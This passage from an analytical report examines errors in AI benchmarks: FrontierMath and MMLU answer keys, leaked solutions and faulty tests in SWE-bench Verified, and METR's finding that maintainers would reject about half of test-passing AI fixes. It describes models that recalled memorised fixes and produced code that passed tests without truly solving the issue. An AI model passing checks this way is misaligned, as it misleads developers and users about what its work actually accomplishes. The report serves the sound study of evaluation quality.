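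OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the largest reported change of any single model. Its Tier 4 score rose from 35% (17 of 48 problems) to 73% (30 of 41). If all seven removed problems had counted as failures, removing them would raise the score to 17 of 41, or 41%. The twelve corrections could add at most twelve correct answers, bringing the score to 29 of 41, or 71%. At least one more correct answer must have come from something else, such as luck on a second attempt or a change in the test setup.

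Reaching 73% also means that GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the corrected problems but only about 60% of those that needed no correction. The simple formula does not predict this gap because it assumes that errors are spread evenly. The gap probably arises because reviewers find errors most easily in problems that models can solve. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, reviewers have a reason to recheck the key, but an error can go unnoticed if the models all give different wrong answers.

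The rise in GPT-5.5's score is also evidence against memorisation. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of a large multiple-choice benchmark, treats a model's agreement with a wrong answer key as a possible sign that it has seen the key. A model that had memorised FrontierMath's original answers would have repeated the wrong ones and lost points when Epoch AI corrected them. GPT-5.5 gained 38 points, even though its developer was the one company with access to the solutions.

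### Scores on the corrected problems

On v2, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports later Tier 4 scores: 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. These scores cover 41 unpublished problems, so GPT-6 Astra missed one and solved four more than Claude Fable 5.1.

The improvement in FrontierMath scores since 2025 reflects both better models and the new answer key. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had the highest score as of September 2025, at 24.83%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in early 2026, still with the old key. If the key's errors were spread evenly, that 50% would correspond to about 87% on the problems with correct answers, the same as Claude Fable 5's score in June. This estimate is rough,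 but it suggests that much of the apparent jump in spring 2026 came from correcting old mistakes.

The near-perfect score also implies that few wrong keys remain in Tier 4 of v2, because when a model independently works out a long number that matches the key, the key is very probably right. This evidence would be weaker if reviewers had changed keys to match answers that AI models proposed, since a later model might make the same mistake as the earlier ones, though human review reduces that risk.

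Even with a correct key, the benchmark tests only problems that have a short, checkable answer. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that creative problems are surprisingly hard to write in this format, so a high score reveals little about a model's ability to write proofs, which are most of what mathematicians produce. When OpenAI announced o3's 25% score, Glazer expected the model to win an Olympiad gold medal easily. The USAMO results soon showed that he was wrong about models of that generation. The argument is less persuasive for the best models of 2026, which do well on both short-answer problems and proofs.

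### Open problems as an outside check

Unsolved research problems avoid both of FrontierMath's weaknesses because they have no answer key to leak or get wrong. AI models solved several famous ones in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematicians Thomas Bloom and Timothy Gowers confirmed the disproof, according to *GPT-5.5 + OpenAI Enterprise + Math Breakthrough*.

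By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture gave a simple condition under which a map built from polynomials could always be reversed by another such map. In November, a proof made with AI established the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers.

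GPT-6 Astra also contributed to prime number results that are less famous but easier to compare with earlier work. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

These results show that high scores in mathematics do not come only from leaked questions and memorised answers. They are also harder than any of the problems in Tier 4, whose writers already knew how to solve them. In that sense, FrontierMath scores did not overstate the best that AI could do in mathematics.

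Famous solutions to open problems are much weaker evidence of how often a model is right in ordinary use. A success rate requires a count of failures, and these solutions are published without one. A model might fail on hundreds of open problems for each one it solves. This hardly matters when answers are easy to check. Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify, so even a thousand wrong candidates would have been quick to reject. But an expert may need weeks to find the gap in a long proof. The work also often involved unreleased models or human collaborators, which a typical user doesn't have.

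Tests with a fixed list of research problems do count failures. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in Epoch AI's separate collection of open problems. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, which challenged AI developers to solve ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, at least a couple of which had been open for years before their authors solved them. The company judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. It had also been confident in another proof, but experts found it to be wrong. Researchers sometimes prompted the model to clarify or refine its reasoning, so the result does not measure the model alone.

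A second round used stricter rules. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, two or three referees graded each answer as they would a paper: essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, publishable after major revisions, or rejected. Scientific American concluded from the results that language models were becoming useful but deeply flawed research assistants. Models have improved since both rounds, but these tests are a better guide than any famous theorem to whether a mathematician can rely on a model's proof.

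### Wrong answer keys in other benchmarks

Errors are also common in other benchmarks, though usually less so than in FrontierMath. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that developers have cited for years. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimated in 2024 that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. The errors were concentrated in certain subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the examined questions had a fault, most often a wrong answer in the key.

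In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for more answer-key errors. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions and picked out the 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and it differed from the key. They could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61. On one economics question about a purchase of imported equipment, the key's answer was that both exports and output would fall, while the models answered that net exports would fall and output would stay the same.

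Earlier reviewers had caught 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new. But unanimous disagreement misses many wrong keys. The earlier review had found 85 wrong keys among these questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. Adding the 29 new errors to those 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or about 2% of the questions.

*From Small to Large* (2026) measured how much such errors matter on a medical benchmark. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the answer keys for 612 questions without seeing other models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key Claude flagged. The reviewer upheld 125 of the flags. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

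Of the 107 questions that all twelve models in the study missed, 65 were flagged for a faulty key, faulty wording, or another equally defensible answer. None of the 60 sampled questions that all twelve solved were flagged. Doctors have not yet confirmed these judgments, but the pattern fits what happened with FrontierMath. As models approach the top of a benchmark, errors in the benchmark account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong, so a score that has stopped rising may reflect errors in the answer key more than the models' ability.

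The features that made FrontierMath hard probably also explain why its error rate was so much higher. One mistake in a long derivation makes an exact answer wrong, few people are qualified to check it, and most of them can't see the problems because they are secret. Wrong answer keys are easier to notice in a public multiple-choice test, although many of MMLU's went uncorrected for years.

Epoch AI has since begun auditing other organisations' benchmarks. In early October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced the programme, called Benchmark Reviews, in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that, of eight benchmarks, one was "Verified", three were "Flawed", and four did not provide enough information to judge. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common serious faults are,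 and a "Flawed" verdict alone does not show whether scores are too high or too low. Users of the four undecided benchmarks cannot know whether to correct the scores, or in which direction.

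## SWE-bench Verified: leaked solutions and tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. It was the standard test of how well AI models program from 2024 to early 2026. As with FrontierMath, critics suspected that models had seen the answers, and the grader rejected some correct solutions. But the evidence of leaks is much stronger for SWE-bench Verified, and its grader also accepts wrong solutions fairly often.

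### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

Programmers use the website GitHub to store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and a history of every change. Users report bugs or ask for features by opening an issue. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which proposes changes to the code and its tests. The project's maintainers can accept or refuse it.

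OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the original SWE-bench was built from resolved issues in 12 Python repositories. Each issue comes with the code as it was before the fix, the accepted change as the reference fix, and two kinds of test. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is applied, so they check whether the problem is gone. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after, so they check that a fix hasn't broken anything else.

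A model gets the issue text and the old code, and edits the files without access to the tests or the reference fix. An automated grader then runs both kinds of test on the edited code, and the task counts as solved only if every test passes.

The grader runs tests rather than comparing the model's code with the reference fix, which makes sense because there are usually several ways to fix a bug. But the project's programmers wrote the tests to check their own solution, sometimes after a discussion that the model can't read. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asked why a function ignored its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires a two-sentence warning in their exact words. A model would have to guess those words because the issue doesn't mention a warning.

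### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

In 2024 OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's makers to remove tasks like this. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other problems, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of these, keeping as many of the longer tasks as possible and drawing the rest at random.

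GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so OpenAI concluded that the original benchmark had understated what models could do. It also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

Most of the remaining tasks are small. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that the developers expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django. Even a perfectly accurate score would therefore mainly measure how well a model fixes small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects.

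### The 2026 audit

In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

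The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. The other 7 faulty tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

One of the narrow tasks, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that the diagrams left out type hints, which programmers add to show, for example, that a variable holds text. The reference fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

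The tests for the task sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, zero is a solution, but the function left it out. The issue describes only this bug. The pull request that fixed it also resolved two other issues, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

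Both faults cause false rejections, which the 2024 screening was supposed to prevent. The screening may have missed them partly because unfair tests are hard to spot by reading. A reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that differs from the reference fix and notice that the tests would reject it. Many of the 2024 reviewers were also new to the projects.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which later proved to have broken tasks of its own.

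### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

Unfair tests helped detect leaks, because a model that meets an unstated requirement may have learned of it in training. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, and that the code it was working on might be older.

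OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference fix and tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much new detail each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models that GPT-5 questioned reproduced details of some tasks word for word.

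In the clearest example, Gemini was given only the task's ID, which consists of the project name (Django) and a number. The bug was in a username check that used a text pattern ending in `$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break could pass. The reference fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Gemini described the bug and wrote out this change with the correct file and line numbers, which even an expert programmer could not have worked out from the ID.

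GPT-5.2's example is less conclusive. It had received a hint from GPT-5 that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and most of the fix follows from that. But GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, which is suspicious because the reference fix has the same check and the hint didn't mention it.

These examples prove that the models saw some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks each model could recall, and a model that recites a fix when questioned might also have solved the bug without remembering it. Similarly, the Llemma models had seen exact GSM8K questions and gained little from it.

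A model can also find the answer during the test. A repository's history may include the human-written fix if the tester doesn't remove it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now deletes all history after the issue date and blocks internet access.

### What the audit implies about scores

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without leaked knowledge, and the other 418 tasks were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best reported score, 80.9%, was 2.7 points lower.

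The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. If it solved all of them only because of leaked knowledge, an equally skilled model without that knowledge would have scored at least 6.2 points lower.

Both calculations depend on questionable assumptions. A model might pass some of the 31 near-impossible tasks without leaked knowledge. OpenAI concedes that a model might happen to create a function like `get_annotation`, and a thorough programmer might notice the other two faults in `nthroot_mod`. If models passed some of the tasks this way, leaks account for less than 6.2 points. The ceiling for a model without leaked knowledge could also be lower than 83.6%, because nobody rechecked the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Those would include any task with unfair tests whose fix o3 had memorised.

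In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, about ten points above the supposed ceiling. Even if it solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must also have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or memorised them. Anthropic screened models' solutions for signs of memorisation, such as comments copied word for word, and concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement over earlier models. That kind of screening is good at catching copied text, but it would probably miss a model that wrote its own code and had memorised only that a function had to be called `get_annotation`.

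Even if all the assumptions held, the 6.2 points would not measure the total effect of leaks. They exclude the ordinary tasks, where having memorized the right file or function could also help. They also include passes that GPT-5.2 may have deserved. If a model fixes a bug properly but passes an unfair test only because it memorized the required name, the leak has prevented a false rejection. This gives the model an unfair advantage over other models, but doesn't necessarily overstate how many bugs it fixed.

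### Why Epoch AI found fewer faulty tasks

In June 2025 Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, which rose to 10% when they also applied it to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved.

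OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of 138 difficult tasks, so it isn't comparable with these figures. The comparable figure is 16.4%, which assumes that the tasks OpenAI didn't audit have no faults. Neither team drew a random sample. Brand and Denain inspected only tasks that all five entries had failed, so they could not find a faulty task that any entry had passed through luck or memory. OpenAI's sample included any task that a single model, o3, did not solve reliably. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the general point that a sample chosen because models failed is useful for learning how tests go wrong, but can't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

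The estimates differ mainly because OpenAI judged 59% of its tasks faulty, while Brand and Denain used a fault rate of 35%. The number of tasks explains little of the difference. To get from 35% to 10% of the benchmark, Brand and Denain must have applied their rate to about 140 tasks, almost exactly as many as OpenAI audited. They deliberately counted borderline cases as faulty to get an upper estimate. But OpenAI had at least six reviewers for each task, any one of whom could raise a problem. People looking for unfair tests tend to find more of them the longer they look, and OpenAI's audit was much more thorough, so its figure is probably closer to the truth. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its page still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%.

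### How much familiarity helps

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested how much models remember by giving ten of them the text of an issue and the name of the project, without any code, and asking which file needed changing. The best model, o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from other popular Python projects, the best result was 53%.

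Some of this is ordinary knowledge, since a programmer who has used Django for years could often name the right file too. About a quarter of the issues also mention the file. But the pattern remained after the team excluded issues that contained file paths or import statements. Models also did worse on newer issues from the same projects, which suggests that they remembered particular tasks as well as the projects. The 2024 screening may explain part of that drop, because it favoured clearly written issues, which make the file easier to guess.

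In another of the team's experiments, models saw only the code just before the place where a fix belonged, with no description of the bug. The share of tasks in which they exactly reproduced at least one part of the reference fix ranged from 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus). Some fixes are only a line or two long, so a good programmer might match a few by chance, but probably not a third of them.

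Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect on scores by making the repositories look unfamiliar without changing how the code behaved. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the model's commands back to the original names, so the official tests still worked.

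| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The team tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop is not typical of the whole benchmark. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. Most of the models' extra effort went into searching. On one Django task, the model took 37 steps with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, but submitted the same fix both times.

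This suggests that models benefit more from being familiar with a project than from having memorized its fixes. A model's knowledge of Django is useful to someone who works on Django, so models had earned some of the points they lost. But those points are misleading for a company whose private code no model has seen.

The drop might also have occurred because the disguise made the code harder to work with. A name like `LedgerSuite`, for example, is a poor description of a set of database queries. Chen and colleagues checked for this by disguising 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise itself does little harm, but the sample is small. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer of these tasks, a difference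 that is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Scores on newly collected issues

The 110 issues came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub issues so that models can't have seen them. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.27% on these issues and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. The best score on it at the time was 19.25%, and the same systems scored much higher on SWE-bench.

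These large gaps cannot be attributed to leaks, because nobody matched the new tasks to the old ones in difficulty and fairness, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. Developers removed more than two thirds of the tasks they screened for SWE-bench Verified. That screening doubled GPT-4o's score, from 16% to 33.2%, even though the old and new tasks came from the same public projects. A benchmark of new issues without equally strict screening would produce much lower scores even if no model had memorised anything.

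A comparison within SWE-bench-Live avoids some of this problem, because all its tasks are new and went through the same process. The best system solved 22.96% of the issues from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects. The other projects were generally simpler, with about half as many files, so the four-point gap may understate the advantage of familiar code. The models could not have memorised fixes to new issues, so this gap too seems to come from knowing the project.

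### Wrong code that passes the tests

The tests also accept incorrect fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined the passing fixes of three AI programming tools, which had scored between 53.0% and 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

One study found that SWE-bench Verified's grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, 7.8% of the passing fixes failed, which lowered the coding tools' scores by an average of 4.5 points. They then had a language model write new tests to check whether the tools' fixes behaved differently from the reference fixes, and found differences in 29.6% of the passing fixes.

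In one example from SymPy, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation was off raised an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The reference fix corrects the faulty check for imaginary numbers, while the tool's fix skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The tool's fix solves the user's problem and passes the benchmark's tests, but the library now accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

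Code can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues judged 77 of the differing fixes by hand and found 22 clearly wrong and 4 clearly right. They couldn't judge the other 51, because the issues didn't specify what the code should do where the fixes differed. Counting only clear errors, they estimated that 11.0% of all passing fixes were wrong, which inflated scores by an average of 6.4 points. If all the undecided fixes were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

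*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-scored the 30 best systems on the leaderboard with stricter tests. The team wrote tests for code that the existing tests never ran, and created plausible but wrong fixes so they could add tests that would catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the fixes that had passed before. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. According to slides presenting the paper, 46% of the 100 rejected fixes the team examined had logic errors and 29% were incomplete, often because the model had fixed the main case and missed related ones.

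Stricter tests can also reject correct code, the problem that OpenAI found. Yu and colleagues generated their tests from the reference fixes, and such tests can reject a valid solution that works differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that the team checked all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference fix. The team revised or removed those tests but may have missed others, so 19.78% is probably a high estimate of the share of passing fixes that are wrong. The 11.0% from Wang and colleagues is probably low, because it counts all undecided cases as correct. Acceptance by a project's maintainers is a stricter standard than any of these tests, because they may reject even a correct fix.

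### How the errors combine

The false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel out. For example, a model might score 80%, which means 400 passes, and pass 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 did. If 11% to 20% of its passes are wrong, they raise its score by 9 to 16 points. Its failures on the other 51 faulty tasks lower its score by between 0 and 10 points, depending on how many of those solutions were in fact correct.

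Grading errors could therefore leave the score anywhere from about one point too low to 16 points too high. If 11% of the passes were wrong and half of the 51 failures were correct, the score would be about four points too high.

That calculation counts a remembered fix as a correct one. An estimate of how the model would do on equally simple bugs in an unfamiliar project must also subtract the advantage of familiarity, which was between 6 and 11 points for the three models that Chen and colleagues tested on the full benchmark. Together, these figures suggest that a score of 80% was roughly 10 to 15 points too high. The margin of error is wide, because the estimates come from different models and the strongest ones may depend less on familiar code. Differences in test setup can change a score by even more. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in its developer's own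 test, according to Brand and Denain, so some published scores were also far too low.

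## Whether project maintainers would accept code that passed the tests

Maintainers may reject a fix that passes every test, for example because it duplicates an existing function or breaks something the tests don't cover. They look for such problems before merging a pull request (PR), which means adding its changes to the project's code, but SWE-bench Verified's grader only runs tests. In March 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. METR had maintainers review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and estimated that maintainers would reject about half of these fixes.

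### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Their projects are 3 of the benchmark's 12 and supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The fixes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models scored about as well on the 95 tasks as on all 500, so the sample was not unusually easy or hard.

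The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether good code was failing the tests. For its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests.

Maintainers reviewed the fixes on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood at the time of the issue. They either accepted each fix or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the fix was to being acceptable. METR asked them to apply their usual standards, with two exceptions. They had to work without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, though METR told them that the fixes had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the models to write proper ones. Overlooking missing tests favoured the models,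 as did METR's decision to delete leftover debugging files.

METR mixed 47 of the human-written reference fixes in with the AI-written ones and did not tell the maintainers who had written each fix. This matters because maintainers may judge a familiar tool by its reputation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined real pull requests in which AI agents tried to make software run faster. Acceptance varied with the agent's record in the project, but the researchers detected no link between acceptance and the fix's content, tests or measurements.

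### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference fixes, although their projects had already merged all of them. Many of the rejections seem to have been narrow, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the reference fixes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

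Under the scoring formula given earlier, dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers reject 32% of good fixes (*a* = 0.32) and never accept a bad one (*b* = 0).

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23% before the correction and 33% after it. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the fixes that passed the tests. The correction lowers that to about 42%, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

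The gap of 24.2 points has a standard error of 2.7, which does not include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 reference fixes, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some reference fixes from their project's history and judged them too leniently, which would make the baseline too high and the true gap smaller. If they sometimes accepted bad AI-written fixes, the true gap is larger.

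METR also tried a looser standard, counting a fix as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The gap before correction was still 23.8 points, so minor objections to nearly acceptable fixes explain only part of the 34.9-point gap.

The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the fixes for pytest, so its large gap may be due as much to that reviewer as to the project.

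The difference can also be measured by task length. The tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half the time were estimated to take a human about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests, and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are less reliable than the gap in percentage points, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

### Which rejections show that the score was wrong

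Maintainers could reject a fix for not solving the issue or having bugs, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality. A fix that passed the tests but had bugs or broke other code was a false acceptance by the grader.

A benchmark score isn't wrong just because maintainers reject the code for poor quality, since the benchmark never tested quality. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a benchmark of 303 tasks, each with one set of tests for whether the code works and a separate set for the kinds of requirements maintainers raise in review.

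The two studies of wrong code described earlier, which estimated that 11% and 20% of passing fixes were wrong, give a rough idea of how many of METR's rejections involved wrong code. The higher figure came from SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests might have rejected some correct code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes a check of 60 Django fixes that passed the benchmark's tests but failed the stricter ones. The researchers concluded that 52 were wrong. For seven of the other eight, the stricter test required an unstated detail, such as the name of a helper function, and for the eighth the test was broken. They also found mistakes in 3 of 30 fixes that had passed both sets of tests, so 20% may not be too high.

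If 11 to 20 of every 100 passing fixes don't work properly, and maintainers have good reason to reject 42 of the 100, the faulty fixes would account for between a quarter and a half of the justified rejections. The other 22 to 31 rejected fixes would work but fall short of the project's standards. This split is approximate because the estimates come from different models and projects.

The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more fixes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, it produced working fixes whose only fault was poor code quality. The next gain, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, came mostly from better code quality.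 GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models, although its test score was similar.

### Good fixes that failed the tests

The maintainers reviewed the 31 fixes that had failed the tests, which covered 27 issues. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for one issue, or 3.7%. If that rate held for all failures, accounting for wrongly rejected fixes would narrow the corrected gap by only about two points. OpenAI, by contrast, found tests that could reject correct code in more than half of the 138 tasks it audited.

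This is partly because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, where unfair tests were more likely to turn up. METR's 31 fixes came from a pilot and a later check, and METR did not select them at random. The sample is also so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%.

The reviewers also had different tasks. OpenAI's engineers looked for any correct solution that the tests might reject, whereas METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge one particular fix. METR would not count a fix that failed an unfair test as wrongly rejected if it also had a bug, or if it worked but was too untidy to merge.

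The two results are compatible, by a rough calculation. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the models METR tested failed about 42% of their tasks. If the models failed every faulty task, those tasks would account for about 39% of all failures, or 10 or 11 of METR's 27 issues. If half of the models' fixes for those issues worked, and maintainers accepted them at the 40% rate they applied to passing AI-written fixes, METR would have found about two issues where the tests wrongly rejected a fix, so finding one is unsurprising. The result suggests that the tests rarely blocked code that maintainers wanted, but it is not good evidence that unfair tests are rare.

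### Whether the gap was growing

After the correction, acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If that trend were real, each new record on the benchmark would exaggerate progress a little more than the last. But METR calls the evidence weak. The estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points and rests on five models. When METR kept only the four models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

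The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further and argues that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It predicts each model's acceptance rate from those of the other models. A flat line did better than a rising one, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. With so few models, however, this method favours the simplest curve. The flat line even beat a curve with a single step up in late 2024, despite the large improvement METR saw between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The data are too sparse to show either that progress had stalled or that the gap was widening.

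### An earlier study of harder tasks

METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, when it gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks came from METR's trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Their solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the March study.

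Claude's code passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Only 4 of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. If half of all passing attempts were acceptable, there would still be a 1-in-16 chance that all four would be rejected. The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and they had no baseline of human-written code to show how strict they were.

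| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Missing tests were the most common problem in the attempts that passed, and the maintainers in the March study had instructions to ignore it. Ignoring missing tests would have left the August result much the same, because every attempt had at least three of the five problems.

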